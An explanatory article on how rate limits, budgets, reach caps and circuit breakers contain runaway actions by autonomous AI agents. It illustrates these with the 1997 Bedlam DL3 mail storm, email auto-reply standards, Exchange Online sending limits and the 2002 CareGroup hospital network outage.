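# Rate limits and blast radius containment for autonomous agent actions

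## How one action becomes thousands, and what a limit can do

Rate limits and blast radius containment are two ways to limit the harm an AI agent does when it makes a mistake. A rate limit caps how many actions a system allows in a given time. The blast radius of a fault is everything the fault can damage before something stops it, and containment means setting in advance how far that damage can spread. Before AI agents existed, engineers built such limits for mail servers, telephone exchanges, computer networks and cloud services, where one faulty message or machine could set off thousands more.

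An agent is an AI model that acts on other systems through tools, over many steps, without a person approving each step. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, for instance to send a message, run a command or delete a record. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request.

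*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents belonging to the company's customers. Nearly half concerned software engineering. Others sent meeting reminders, retrieved patients' records or traded cryptocurrency. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Anthropic's model, Claude, judged each call on its own, with little information about the surrounding systems. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would make about eight that nobody can undo. People don't always review calls before they run; among experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, more than 40% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically.

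### Repetition, fan-out and propagation

The simplest way for harm to grow is repetition. An agent's call fails, the agent reads the error and tries again, and nothing in the loop changes the next attempt. Or the call succeeds, but the agent wrongly concludes that it failed and repeats it. One call a second makes 3,600 calls an hour. The harm grows only in proportion to time, which leaves a chance to notice it.

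Fan-out is the number of recipients, tasks or agents that one action reaches or starts. A message to a mailing list has a fan-out equal to the length of the list, and its whole effect arrives at once, which leaves less chance to stop it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which a coordinator splits a job among *n* agents that work in parallel and then gathers their results. Together, the *n* workers process *n* times as much text as one would, and a mistake in their shared instructions reaches all of them.

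In propagation, other agents or people act on a faulty output, and the agent that made the original error may have finished its work long before. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow and compared each run with a matched run without the planted error. An agent that receives an error may adopt, revise or reject it, and the workflow determines who reads the result. The researchers used the responses of single agents and the connections between them to predict how much an error would change each system's final output. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, against 0.47 for direct regression. The tasks involved answering questions, not deleting records or moving money, but the result is still a reason to measure how many others an output reaches separately from how likely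 each of them is to act on it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) advises organisations to test agents together even when each has passed its own safety evaluation, because their interaction alone can cause feedback loops and cascades. Testing agents one at a time will miss some of these.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of people whom one patient infects. The same arithmetic works for actions. Suppose that one action reaches *k* recipients, and that each recipient has a probability *p* of responding with another action of the same kind. The average number of further actions is then the reproduction number:

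R = *kp*

If each action triggers R more on average, the first leads to R actions, those lead to R², and so on. The expected total, counting the original, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + ... This sum equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1 and has no finite value if R is 1 or more.

Suppose an email goes to a list of 1,000 people, and each person has a 0.2% chance of replying to everyone whenever a message arrives. The email draws two replies on average (1,000 × 0.002), those two draw four, and those four draw eight. The tenth round of replies would contain 1,024 messages, bringing the total to 2,047 messages and about two million deliveries.

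Now suppose the mail server refuses any message with more than 400 recipients, and senders respond by writing to 400 people instead. This 60% cut in the audience lowers R to 0.8, so the chain of messages shrinks instead of growing, and the expected total falls to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five messages. A limit just under the threshold gives weak protection. A cap of 490 would also put R below 1, at 0.98, but the expected total would be 50 messages.

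Only the product *kp* matters, so in theory persuading people to reply less often would work as well as lowering *k*. But an administrator can set *k* in a configuration file and has much less control over *p*.

The same formula applies to repetition. If each failed call has a 99% chance of triggering one retry, R is 0.99 and the expected run is 100 calls. If the retry is certain, R is 1 and the loop never ends.

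These are averages, and individual outcomes vary widely. If recipients decide independently, then at R = 0.8 there is a 45% chance that nobody replies, while the standard deviation of the total is about ten messages, twice the mean. At R = 2, roughly one message in five still leads to a chain that dies out, so a trial run in which the chain dies out is poor evidence that a system is below the threshold. R is a good guide to whether growth starts, but it predicts the final size poorly because the formula assumes that *k* and *p* stay constant. On a real list, the same people receive every message, some get angrier, some leave, and the server slows down.

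*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that create further agents. Wang counts only the new agents that receive authority to take irreversible actions. An agent that creates three others stays below the threshold if, on average, fewer than a third of them get that authority. Wang assumes that each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The calculated chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree of agents is then 1.23% at R = 0.6, 9.68% at R = 1 and 51.86% at R = 1.4.

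In the more striking calculation, each agent is 500 times safer, with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. At R = 0.6, the overall risk drops to 0.0025%. At R = 1.4, it barely falls, to 51.10%, because a tree that grows forever keeps adding chances of failure. No real tree grows forever, and Wang treats the model as a diagnostic. Still, it suggests that making agents more reliable doesn't replace the need to limit how they multiply.

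A low R is not enough either. Wang's branching model assumes that agents fail independently, but agents that run on the same model or use the same tool may all fail together. If a shared defect has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is at least 2% however small R is. The actual tree may also be far larger than its expected size, so Wang keeps a hard limit on the risk in each run and calls for separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once.

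Models of false claims that pass between agents have a similar threshold. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a reproduction number, R, as the expected number of further false contributions from one false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calculates R by multiplying the rate at which agents adopt an error by a measure of how densely they are connected, then dividing by the rate at which they recover from it. Faster correction therefore lowers R even if operators leave the connections unchanged.

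### The token bucket

Most rate limiters in computing use some version of the token bucket. The bucket holds up to *B* tokens and gains *r* new ones per second, and any that would overfill it are lost. Each action takes one token. When the bucket is empty, the system can delay the next action, reject it, or allow it but mark it as lower priority.

During a period *t*, actions can use only the tokens in the bucket at the start, at most *B*, and those added since, at most *rt*, so the number of admitted actions cannot exceed *B* + *rt*. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with a bucket of four tokens that gains one every three milliseconds. If a packet arrives every millisecond, five pass and the bucket holds too little for the sixth. The burst allowance *B* exists because legitimate traffic is irregular, and requiring strictly even spacing would penalize a sender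 for one late packet.

*Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists the bucket sizes and refill rates for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. For one type of read-only request, the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 20 a second. A program can therefore make 100 of these requests at once and 20 a second after that, or up to 72,100 in an hour.

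Nearly all of that hourly figure comes from the *rt* term, which grows for as long as the limiter runs, so a rate limit slows a runaway agent but doesn't stop it. The bound also applies only to a single bucket. The textbook chapter shows that *N* senders with a bucket each can together send *N* times as much, so an agent that starts 49 helpers with their own buckets multiplies its limit by 50. AWS avoids this within a region by counting requests per customer account, regardless of which program sends them.

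### Rate, concurrency, budget and reach

A rate limit is one of several caps that an operator can place on an agent. A concurrency cap restricts how many calls or agents run at once. A budget restricts the total calls, time, text or money that a task may use, however slowly it uses them. A reach cap, like the 400-recipient rule above, restricts how many targets each action can affect. Operators can also use circuit breakers, which cut off calls once failures or costs cross a threshold and permit them again only after a test or a review.

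The table applies each cap alone to a hypothetical agent stuck in a loop for 24 hours, messaging a list of 1,000 people.

| Cap | Setting | Most it permits in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Burst of 10 calls, then 1 a minute | 1,450 calls, 1.45 million deliveries |
| Concurrency | 5 calls at once, 2 seconds each | 216,000 calls, 216 million deliveries |
| Budget | 200 calls for the task | 200 calls, 200,000 deliveries |
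| Reach | 400 recipients per call | No limit on calls or deliveries |

The concurrency cap does badly because the rate it allows depends on how long each call takes, so a faster mail server would loosen it. It is still useful for protecting the receiving system from too much simultaneous work and for stopping agents from multiplying without end. The budget, in effect a token bucket that never refills, is the only cap in the table that ends the loop. But it must be large enough for the longest legitimate task, and a fault in the first minute can use up all of it.

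The reach cap was the one that brought the email storm below the threshold, although it looks useless alone. It limits how many people can respond to each message, while the other caps limit one agent's output. Combined with the budget, it limits the looping agent to 80,000 deliveries.

### When a rate limit bounds the damage

That last figure is the product of two limits, and so is the bound on damage in general. If no single action can do more than *D* damage, a token bucket limits the total to *D*(*B* + *rt*). If nothing limits *D*, the token bucket doesn't limit the total damage either. For example, an agent may be able to delete an entire database with a single call, which any rate limit that lets the agent work would allow.

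AWS limits both launch requests and the number of machines launched, because one request can ask for many machines. The bucket for launch requests holds five tokens and gains two a second. If AWS counted only requests, five requests for 1,000 machines each could pass at once. A second bucket therefore counts machines. It holds 1,000 tokens and also gains two a second. A customer can launch 1,000 machines in one request or several, but no more than 1,120 within the first minute.

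Counting the things affected works when they are countable and roughly alike. One database may matter more than a thousand test machines, and in such cases the designer has to limit *D* by restricting what the agent can access. Huang and Zhou describe blast radius control as a series of nested barriers: isolation of the running program, then of its files, then restrictions on its network access, and outside those, rate limits and budgets. They also note that each tighter barrier removes some of the agent's ability to do its job, so the designer has to find the tightest one that still allows the task.

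AWS throttles requests to keep its service running well and to share it fairly among customers. In its general guidance for builders, it recommends load testing a service to find how many requests it can process, then throttling any beyond that. AWS's own bucket for terminating machines holds 1,000 tokens and gains 20 a second, so a customer's agent could shut down 1,000 of the wrong machines at once without exceeding the limit or harming the service. The question for agents is which traffic limits also suit actions, whose harm may have little to do with the load they create.

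## Mail storms: Microsoft's Bedlam DL3 and the rules for automatic replies

On the morning of 14 October 1997, a Microsoft employee noticed that the company address book listed them on a mailing list called Bedlam DL3. The employee wrote to the list to ask why they were on it and how to get off. Thousands of people received the message, and many replied to all.

The main account of what followed is Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), which Larry Osterman wrote for the blog of the team that makes Exchange, the company's mail server. Bliss's *I Survived Bedlam3* (2013) gives the date. Bliss, who was writing Exchange training courses at the time, was not on the list but lost the use of email along with everyone else.

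### The storm

According to Osterman, a developer in the IT department had created several lists for a new tool to manage communication with employees. Each list held about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. Bliss remembers instead that the lists were for sorting employees into security groups, and adds that nobody meant them to carry mail. But any employee could send mail to one.

Most of the replies read "Me too!" Others pointed out that replying to all was slowing down the mail system, but they sent these warnings to the whole list too. On a list of 13,000, the reproduction number passes 1 when the average member has more than a one in 13,000 chance of answering each message. Even if 99.9% of members had ignored every message, each message would still have drawn 13 replies.

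Osterman calculated his totals from assumptions, not server logs. He assumed that 1,000 of the 13,000 members replied. Each reply went to 13,000 mailboxes, for a total of 13 million deliveries. Some members had also set their mail programs to request receipts, so every copy of their reply triggered another message back to them. If a fifth of the 1,000 had done this, the receipts added 200 × 13,000, or 2.6 million, bringing the count to the famous total of more than 15 million messages in about an hour.

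The other famous figure, 195 gigabytes, depends on how Exchange routed mail. Each message carried a hidden list of its actual recipients, separate from the "To" line that users see. Osterman assumes 130 recipients per server and 100 bytes per address, so even an empty message carried 13 kilobytes of addresses. Fifteen million such messages would carry 195 gigabytes. Osterman describes the 130 as a tenth of the list, but a tenth of 13,000 is 1,300, as Macewan pointed out on a New Zealand network operators' mailing list in December 2004. With 1,300, the total would be nearly two terabytes. Osterman also counts the same long header for each receipt, although a receipt goes to one person. Both famous figures are estimates, though people often repeat them as measurements.

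Osterman also gives the list's size as 13,000 in most places and 25,000 in one. The larger figure still appears in press reports, but 13,000 is probably right. Osterman's description of the crash is consistent only with 13,000, and Bliss gives the same number. Bliss also repeats Osterman's totals, though, and may have taken all these figures from the same source. The 25,000 may be a quarter of the 100,000 or more mailboxes that Microsoft had by 2004, when Osterman was writing.

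### The crash that repeated itself

In Osterman's view, Exchange could have delivered 15 million messages easily. The worse problem was a bug in the message transfer agent, a program that moved mail between servers. It crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after processing the first 8,000, so the other 5,000 people on the list got nothing. When the program restarted, the message was still in its queue, so it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again.

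At this point the storm continued even without new replies. Every restart led to a crash, and every restart after a crash produced 8,000 duplicates. Shutting the program down didn't help, because messages kept collecting in the mail store and started moving as soon as the program came back up. Microsoft's *XADM*, a support article for Exchange 5.0, describes the same symptom, a transfer agent that fails repeatedly when a burst of replies goes to a very large list.

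The engineers therefore had to repair the program before they could restart it safely. They also tried to clear its queues, but millions of copies were still moving between servers, and recovery took about two days of constant work. In any system that stores its pending work, stopping the process only postpones the damage if the same queue is still there when the process restarts.

### The first fix: a cap on recipients

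The Exchange team then added a setting that let administrators limit the number of recipients per message across a whole site. Osterman wrote that this "neatly prevents" a repeat. In principle it does, without requiring any judgement about what a storm looks like, because a cap below 13,000 would have blocked the first message before anyone could reply to it.

The effect of a recipient cap depends on how it counts distribution groups. Connection Cloud Support's *Exchange Online Sending and Receiving Limits*, a reseller's copy of the rules for Microsoft's cloud mail service, treats a group in the organisation's address book as one recipient, so a message to a group of 13,000 people passes a cap that would stop a message to 13,000 typed addresses. Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits* requires very large groups to either restrict who can send to them or have someone approve messages.

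Permissions also leave gaps, because someone has to be able to write to everyone. A post on Microsoft's developer blog (2014) describes a senior executive who announced to all employees that a product was ready for internal testing. A second executive meant to answer only the first but pressed "reply all". A rule blocked ordinary staff from writing to the all-employees list, but senior executives were exempt, so the whole company received the reply.

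Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes a mail storm caused by automatic recall reports. Somebody had mistakenly given all 2,500 members of an internal list permission to send mail in the list's name. One member sent a message to the list with the list as the sender, realised the mistake and tried to recall it. Each recipient's copy of Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, handles a recall and reports success or failure to the sender. Because the sender was the list, each report went to all 2,500 members. If every copy reported once, that makes 6.25 million automatic deliveries.

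Members of a list small enough to pass the cap can still reply to it repeatedly. CBS News, in *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared…*, reported another storm at Microsoft in January 2019, 21 years after Bedlam.

### The second fix: a detector

In May 2020, nearly 23 years after the Bedlam storm, Microsoft finished releasing a feature that reacts to storms as they happen. According to Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020), the feature was triggered when a thread received 10 reply-alls to more than 5,000 recipients within 60 minutes. Exchange then acted as a circuit breaker with a timed reset, blocking further reply-alls to that thread for four hours and sending each person who tried a notice explaining why.

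Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's software since 1996, calls the long wait a mystery in Practical 365's *Email Storm Suppression Took Its Time Coming*. He finds the high threshold reasonable because only very large organisations have lists that could cause the service trouble. That threshold protects servers. It did not cover four thousand people who each receive fifty pointless replies, although they have a real complaint.

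A year later, Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021) announced a lower default threshold and options for administrators to change most of the numbers or switch the feature off.

| Setting | 2020 rule | Default from 2021 | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients on the thread | More than 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Reply-alls that trip the detector | 10 | 10 | 2 to 20 |
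| Period for counting them | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Fixed |
| Length of the block | 4 hours | 6 hours | 1 to 24 hours |

Unlike the cap, the detector lets the first messages through. On a list the size of Bedlam DL3, ten replies produce 130,000 deliveries, about 1% of the 13 million in Osterman's estimate. The strictest setting, two replies, would cut that to 26,000 but would also block many ordinary conversations after the second reply.

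Slow storms can still get past the detector. Nine replies an hour never trigger the default setting, yet over a day they would put 2.8 million messages into the mailboxes of a 13,000-member list. Administrators can't lengthen the 60-minute period to catch them. The block also covers only the thread, so someone can restart the storm by sending a new message to the same list. The detector counts reply-alls, so it does not address automatic reports like those of 2006. Microsoft said in 2020 that the first version was already reducing the impact of storms inside the company, but gave no figures.

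### ARMM, a program that answered itself

People eventually stop because they get bored, go home or notice that they are making things worse. A program has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. Users of Usenet, a network of public discussion boards called newsgroups, learned this in 1993 from a program written to keep order.

Richard Depew had proposed letting moderators remove posts after publication instead of approving each one beforehand. His program, ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation), was supposed to cancel posts from sites that allowed anonymous posting. It cancelled a post by issuing a control message. The Jargon File's *ARMM* explains that ARMM's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages, so it reacted to one of those, then to its reaction, and so on.

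About 200 messages landed in news.admin.policy, the newsgroup where people discussed how Usenet was run. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, dates the flood to the night of 30 March, while Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* dates it to 31 March. Each message added text to the subject line and identifier of the one before, until the headers alone filled several screens. At least one mail system crashed. Some readers, who paid line charges for their Usenet feeds, were furious. Templeton's research suggests that this was the first Usenet flood anyone called spam. Depew also used the word when he apologised for it.

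Two hundred messages is far fewer than Bedlam's millions, but the headers kept growing, so the total volume rose faster than the message count. If each header is longer than the last by the same amount, doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the added text. A limit on the number of messages alone would not have accounted for this. The obvious fix is to make a program ignore its own output, and some AI agent workflows now ignore events created by bots for the same reason. Templeton notes that people later controlled newsgroup spam with better-engineered cancelling programs based on Depew's principle.

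### How mail programs avoid answering each other

ARMM looped without any other program, but loops more often involve two programs that each work correctly alone. Suppose Ana and Ben are both on holiday, and each has an automatic "out of office" reply. When a message from Ana reaches Ben's mailbox, his program sends her a notice. Ana's program answers the notice, Ben's answers that, and the exchange continues until one of them returns. Every message triggers exactly one more, so R is 1.

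*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) gives the standard remedy. An automatic reply should carry the header field "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", and programs should not automatically answer any message whose Auto-Submitted field has a value other than "no". When Ben's notice reaches Ana, Ana's program detects this field and does not reply, so the exchange ends after one automatic message. Scheduled messages, such as a nightly report, carry the value "auto-generated" instead, and programs should not automatically answer those either.

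Marking works only if the sending program applies the mark and the receiving program checks it. In case one of them doesn't, a further rule says that an "out of office" program should not send the same reply to the same sender more than once within several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default. If neither program used the mark, Ben's would send one notice, Ana's would answer once, and Ben's would not reply again because it had already replied to Ana that week. This rule is a very low rate limit for each correspondent. A limit of, say, 100 replies a day for the whole program would have let the loop continue every day.

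Moore also tries to keep each reply from reaching many people. An automatic response should normally go to one recipient, at the return address that the mail system recorded. It should not go to the "Reply-To" address, because a human sender may have set that to an entire mailing list, expecting only people to use it. An absence notice should go out only if the absent person's address appears among the original message's recipients, which excludes most mailing-list mail. These rules are meant to prevent what programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", where one incoming message causes a program to send several, each of which triggers the same bug.

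However, a single address can belong to a list. In the 2006 storm at Microsoft, every report went to one address that reached 2,500 people. A program that follows the one-recipient rule can't distinguish a list from a person unless it knows who receives mail sent to the address. Moore also acknowledges that return addresses are easy to forge, so the rules limit the damage an attacker can do but cannot entirely prevent attacks. Most of the rules are also recommendations, using "should" rather than "must".

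The rules for error messages are stricter. When a server can't deliver a message that it has accepted, it sends a notification to the sender. If that notification also fails, a second notification could start a loop between two servers. RFC 5321 (Klensin, 2008), the specification of the protocol that carries mail between servers, therefore requires every such notification to have an empty return address and forbids servers to send one to an empty address. It also forbids error messages in response to error messages "under any circumstances".

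### Counting hops

A message can also loop without anyone replying to it. If Ana's account forwards everything to Ben's, and Ben's forwards everything to Ana's, one message will circulate between them. Suppressing replies won't stop this loop, and there may be no automatic response to mark. But each server adds a "Received:" line to the header of any message it handles, so a server can count those lines and reject the message when there are too many.

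Klensin calls this method effective, "although rarely optimal", and recommends a threshold of at least 100 lines. Legitimate mail sometimes passes through many servers, and a low threshold would reject it. The price is that a loop may go around many times before it ends. Servers can use other methods, but they must have some way to detect and stop simple loops. (The IETF's *Protocol Action*, from the body that maintains the Internet's technical standards, records its approval of an updated version of the specification as a full Internet Standard.)

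Counting hops limits the length of a chain but not the number of branches. If each pass through a faulty forwarding rule made two copies instead of one, more than a million copies would exist after 20 passes, well before any of them reached 100 lines. Counting hops also doesn't catch the two holiday programs, because each reply is a new message whose count starts from zero. The count can also be lost when mail passes through a gateway into another system. Klensin warns that gateways that rebuild messages from the visible "To" and "Cc" fields have repeatedly caused loops, especially with mailing lists.

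Exchange Online uses similar counters inside its own service. Administrators can write rules that redirect messages or send them to someone for approval, and two such rules can trigger each other in a loop. Microsoft describes hidden header fields that count how many times a message has been through the rules. When the count gets too high, Exchange drops the message, logs the event and normally tells the original sender.

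### Limits on external recipients in late 2026

None of these rules is meant to stop one account from sending bulk mail to strangers, whether the sender is a spammer who has taken over the account or a business program. Microsoft has spent more than two years trying to limit this in Exchange Online, with mixed success.

Each mailbox already had a limit of 10,000 recipients in any 24 hours. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a tighter limit within it, of 2,000 recipients outside the organisation. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024), enforcement was to begin in January 2025 for new customers and later that year for existing ones, but the company moved the start to October 2025 and then to April 2026, with existing customers to follow in October 2026.

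The limit never took effect. Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) withdrew it indefinitely on 6 January 2026, after customers said it would cause "significant operational challenges", particularly because the available bulk-sending services were so limited. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) likewise attributes the decision to customer feedback and the lack of a viable replacement. Microsoft still wants to stop spam and keep business applications from sending bulk mail through ordinary mailboxes, but says it will look for less disruptive ways to do so.

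A recipient count is the same for 3,000 invoices as for 3,000 fraudulent messages, so a cap low enough to stop the fraud also stops the invoices. Customers will accept such a cap only if they have another way to send the invoices.

A second limit, on the organisation as a whole, did survive. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) sets the number of external recipients that an organisation with *n* paid email licences can reach in any 24 hours:

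500 × *n*^0.7 + 9,500

The formula gives a quota of 10,000 recipients for one licence, 22,059 for 100 and 324,979 for 10,000. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra licence adds less than the one before. Once an organisation passes its quota, Exchange blocks further external mail until the total for the previous 24 hours falls below the quota.

This limit was also late. Microsoft began enforcing it in April 2025 for organisations with up to 25 licences. Microsoft's *New Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) had scheduled enforcement for all larger organisations that spring, but those with more than 500 licences did not have to comply until March and April 2026. Enforcement in the main US government version of the service was due to start in September 2026.

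The organisation-wide limit counts mail that the older recipient cap missed. Exchange expands a distribution group before counting, so a message to a group with 1,000 external members uses 1,000 of the quota. A thousand messages to the same person also use 1,000. Automatic replies, receipts and delivery failures don't count, so preventing loops between mail programs still depends on the marking rules. Mail within the organisation doesn't count either, so this limit would not have applied to Bedlam.

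The company-wide limit also creates a shared risk. In a company with 100 licences, three runaway mailboxes could send 30,000 messages while staying within their own limits of 10,000 each, which would exceed the company's quota of 22,059. To protect outside recipients, Exchange would then block external mail from the other 97 people too. The cancelled mailbox limit would have helped, since the three mailboxes could have used only 6,000 of the quota.

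The most recent change tightens the quota for customers Microsoft has less reason to trust. Under Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), an organisation on a trial subscription can email up to 500 external recipients a day, down from 5,000. A new paying organisation gets 10% of its normal quota for the first 30 days and 25% for the next 30. With 100 licences, that means about 2,200 recipients a day in the first month, 5,500 in the second, and 22,059 after that. Ten thousand free licences for schools and universities now add about 7,900 recipients to the quota, compared with 315,000 for the same number of paid licences. Microsoft scheduled these changes to reach all customers by the end of November 2026.

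## Broadcast storms: a hospital network in 2002 and the ARPANET in 1980

A mail server can count how many servers have handled a message and reject it if there are too many. Ethernet, which connects the computers in most offices, has no such counter. If an Ethernet network contains a loop, a message can circulate until somebody breaks the loop, and in many layouts the message also multiplies.

### How one frame fills a network

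Ethernet carries data in frames, each with a source address and a destination address. Switches, which older documents call bridges, pass frames from one cable to another. When a frame arrives, the switch records which port (cable socket) leads to the source address, then looks up the port for the destination. If it finds one, it sends the frame through that port only. Otherwise, it copies the frame to every port except the one where it arrived. It does the same with a broadcast, which is a frame for every computer on the network. Computers rely on broadcasts for routine jobs, such as finding the hardware address of a machine they need to contact.

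If three switches form a triangle, a broadcast never dies out. The first switch sends a copy to each of the other two, they pass those copies to each other, and the copies keep circling in opposite directions. Each copy between switches triggers exactly one more, so R is 1. Additional links make the copies multiply. *Loops in Ethernet Topologies*, a teaching page from the University of Houston, follows one frame through a mesh of four switches as it becomes three copies, then seven, then 14. R is therefore about 2, and another 18 doublings would produce more than three million copies.

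The number of copies stops growing only when the cables are full. The switches then drop surplus copies along with ordinary traffic. The storm also makes the switches' address records unreliable. Copies from the same source keep arriving on different ports, so the switches keep changing the port recorded for that source and may send ordinary frames the wrong way.

### Spanning tree, and how it fails

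Perlman (1985), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Computation of a Spanning Tree*, gave two reasons why it isn't enough to avoid connecting switches in a loop. A network without loops has no backup path when a cable or switch fails, and in a large network somebody will eventually create a loop by accident. Perlman did not want people to be able to bring down a network "merely by plugging a cable into the wrong place".

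Perlman's algorithm, the basis of the spanning tree protocol, keeps the spare cables connected but blocks enough ports that only one path remains between any two points. Every switch has a unique number, and the switch with the lowest number becomes the root. The root sends a short control message, every two seconds by default. Other switches pass on the information, adding their own distance from the root, and each keeps open its port with the shortest route to the root. On each cable, the switch nearest the root also keeps its port open. Every other port blocks data but still receives control messages. If those messages stop, the switch treats the old path as broken and opens the port.

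Perlman considered loops "far more serious than temporary partitions", so the protocol opens a port slowly. According to Cisco, the original version takes about 50 seconds, with 20 for old information to expire and 30 to check for loops.

A blocked port stays blocked only while control messages keep arriving. Cisco's guide to spanning tree failures, revised in September 2026, attributes most of them to a massive loss of these messages. Messages may be lost because a cable works in only one direction, a switch's processor is too busy to send them, or a link is too full to carry them. A loop can cause the last two problems itself. Its traffic fills the links, so control messages get lost and the port that should block the loop stays open, even though one control message could break the loop if it got through.

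A switch could instead keep its port blocked when the messages stop, but then the backup path would not open after a real failure. The messages can stop because a link is broken or congested, and the protocol treats both cases as a broken link. Cisco no longer recommends the original version for working networks. It recommends newer variants, with routers dividing the network where practical.

The default timers also assume that no two switches are more than seven hops apart. Each control message carries an age that increases at every switch, and switches discard the information once its age passes the 20-second maximum. If each switch adds one second, a port two hops from the root can wait about 18 seconds for the next message, long enough to miss nine. A port ten hops away can wait only ten seconds, or five missed messages. A distant switch therefore tolerates less congestion, though the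 network may run normally for years before congestion occurs.

### The CareGroup outage

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, was the main hospital in a group called CareGroup in 2002. *All Systems Down*, Berinato's day-by-day account for CIO magazine, describes how its network grew. When two hospitals merged in 1996, engineers plugged one hospital's network into a central switch at the other. They connected the medical image archive in 1998 and a new data centre in 1999. John Halamka, the group's chief information officer, later called the result a "network of extension cords to extension cords". The network had switches throughout and no routers to divide it.

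On the afternoon of Wednesday 13 November 2002, the network slowed down after a researcher started sharing a large amount of data with colleagues. Berinato puts the amount at several gigabytes, while Halamka (2008), in *The CareGroup Network Outage*, recalls hundreds of gigabytes going to many recipients at once. According to Anne Barnard's *Boston Globe* story, which shyam reproduced on an engineering mailing list in *News Article "Beth Israel Deaconess copes with a massive computer crash"*, Halamka phoned the researcher, who pulled the plug out of the wall. By then the data was already circulating in a loop, so removing its source didn't stop it.

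Staff first tried to find the source of the traffic by switching off parts of the network, which made things worse. Each shutdown changed the network's layout, so the remaining switches had to recalculate their paths, and this took so much processing power that they stopped carrying data. Within 15 minutes the team turned everything back on. That evening they identified a spanning tree loop and cut some backup links. The network then ran well, and everyone went home.

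The network had recovered mainly because few people were using it. By 8 a.m. on Thursday, with doctors and nurses back at work, it was failing again. The team then spent seven hours trying to put routing between the main hospital and the group's outlying hospitals, but never got it working. Soon after 4 p.m., the hospital called in Cisco.

Cisco's engineers needed to check 25,000 ports, but their queries could not get through the congested network. Someone found old modems in a closet, and the team used them to reach the core switches by telephone. By 9 p.m. they had traced the problem to the image archive, ten hops from the nearest core switch.

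Berinato describes data getting lost at the eighth hop, but Halamka's technical explanation, in shyam's post, matches Cisco's. Both say that the seven-hop limit comes from the timing of control messages and affects whether switches can agree on a loop-free layout. No switch enforced the limit, so engineers could connect an eighth, ninth and tenth switch. Robert Love, a standards engineer whose email appears in the same post, wrote that it would have been understandable if traffic had simply stopped after seven hops. Instead, exceeding the limit put the whole network at risk.

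Overnight, Cisco flew in a router, and the team placed it between the archive and the rest of the network. This isolated the largest known fault, but the network was still saturated on Friday morning. Restarting two core switches helped only briefly. The hospital then shut the network down completely and went back to paper. Berinato puts that decision at 10 a.m. on Friday, while a hospital IT executive quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *It's 1984 when electrons stop flowing* puts the shutdown at 4 p.m.

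A complete shutdown was in some ways easier to manage than a network that worked intermittently. While the network was intermittent, staff could sometimes enter an order or a result, but could not tell whether anyone had received it. On Thursday, results that doctors normally got within 45 minutes took as long as five hours. With the computers off, runners carried about 3,000 lab results a day around the hospital, and older doctors taught younger ones to write prescriptions by hand. Halamka says the outage harmed no patients. The hospital's review found delays in care but no effect on clinical outcomes.

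Accounts differ on whether the emergency room closed. Berinato cites state health department documents showing that it closed for four hours on Thursday. *Computer Crash* (Kilbridge, 2003), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that it stayed open and that admissions continued at the usual volume. Both could be partly right if the hospital diverted ambulances but still treated walk-in patients, though the documents are the more specific evidence.

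On Saturday the engineers found two more places that were eight hops out. They built a new core with routers and turned it on that night. A faulty network card and a memory leak caused more problems on Sunday, and Halamka declared the crisis over at noon on Monday. According to the *Globe*, the hospital planned to spend $3 million replacing the entire network. It had approved an overhaul on 1 October, six weeks before the crash.

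Halamka later thought it would have been faster to stop the researcher's traffic and then undo every change the team had made since the trouble began, because each attempted repair had altered the network they were trying to diagnose. Even if this approach had restored service sooner, the image archive would still have been ten hops away, so another burst of traffic could have brought the network down again.

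### Storm control on a switch port

Many switches can limit a storm at the port where it enters. Cisco's *Port-Based Traffic Control* describes a switch that counts incoming traffic over one second, separately for broadcasts, multicasts (frames for a group of computers) and unicasts (frames for one computer). An administrator sets a threshold as a percentage of the port's capacity, a number of bits per second or a number of packets per second. When traffic of one type reaches the threshold, the switch blocks that type on that port.

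A second, lower threshold can determine when the block ends. In Cisco's example, the switch blocks unicast traffic at 87% of capacity and lets it through again once it falls below 65%. With only one threshold, traffic close to the limit could make the block turn on and off every second.

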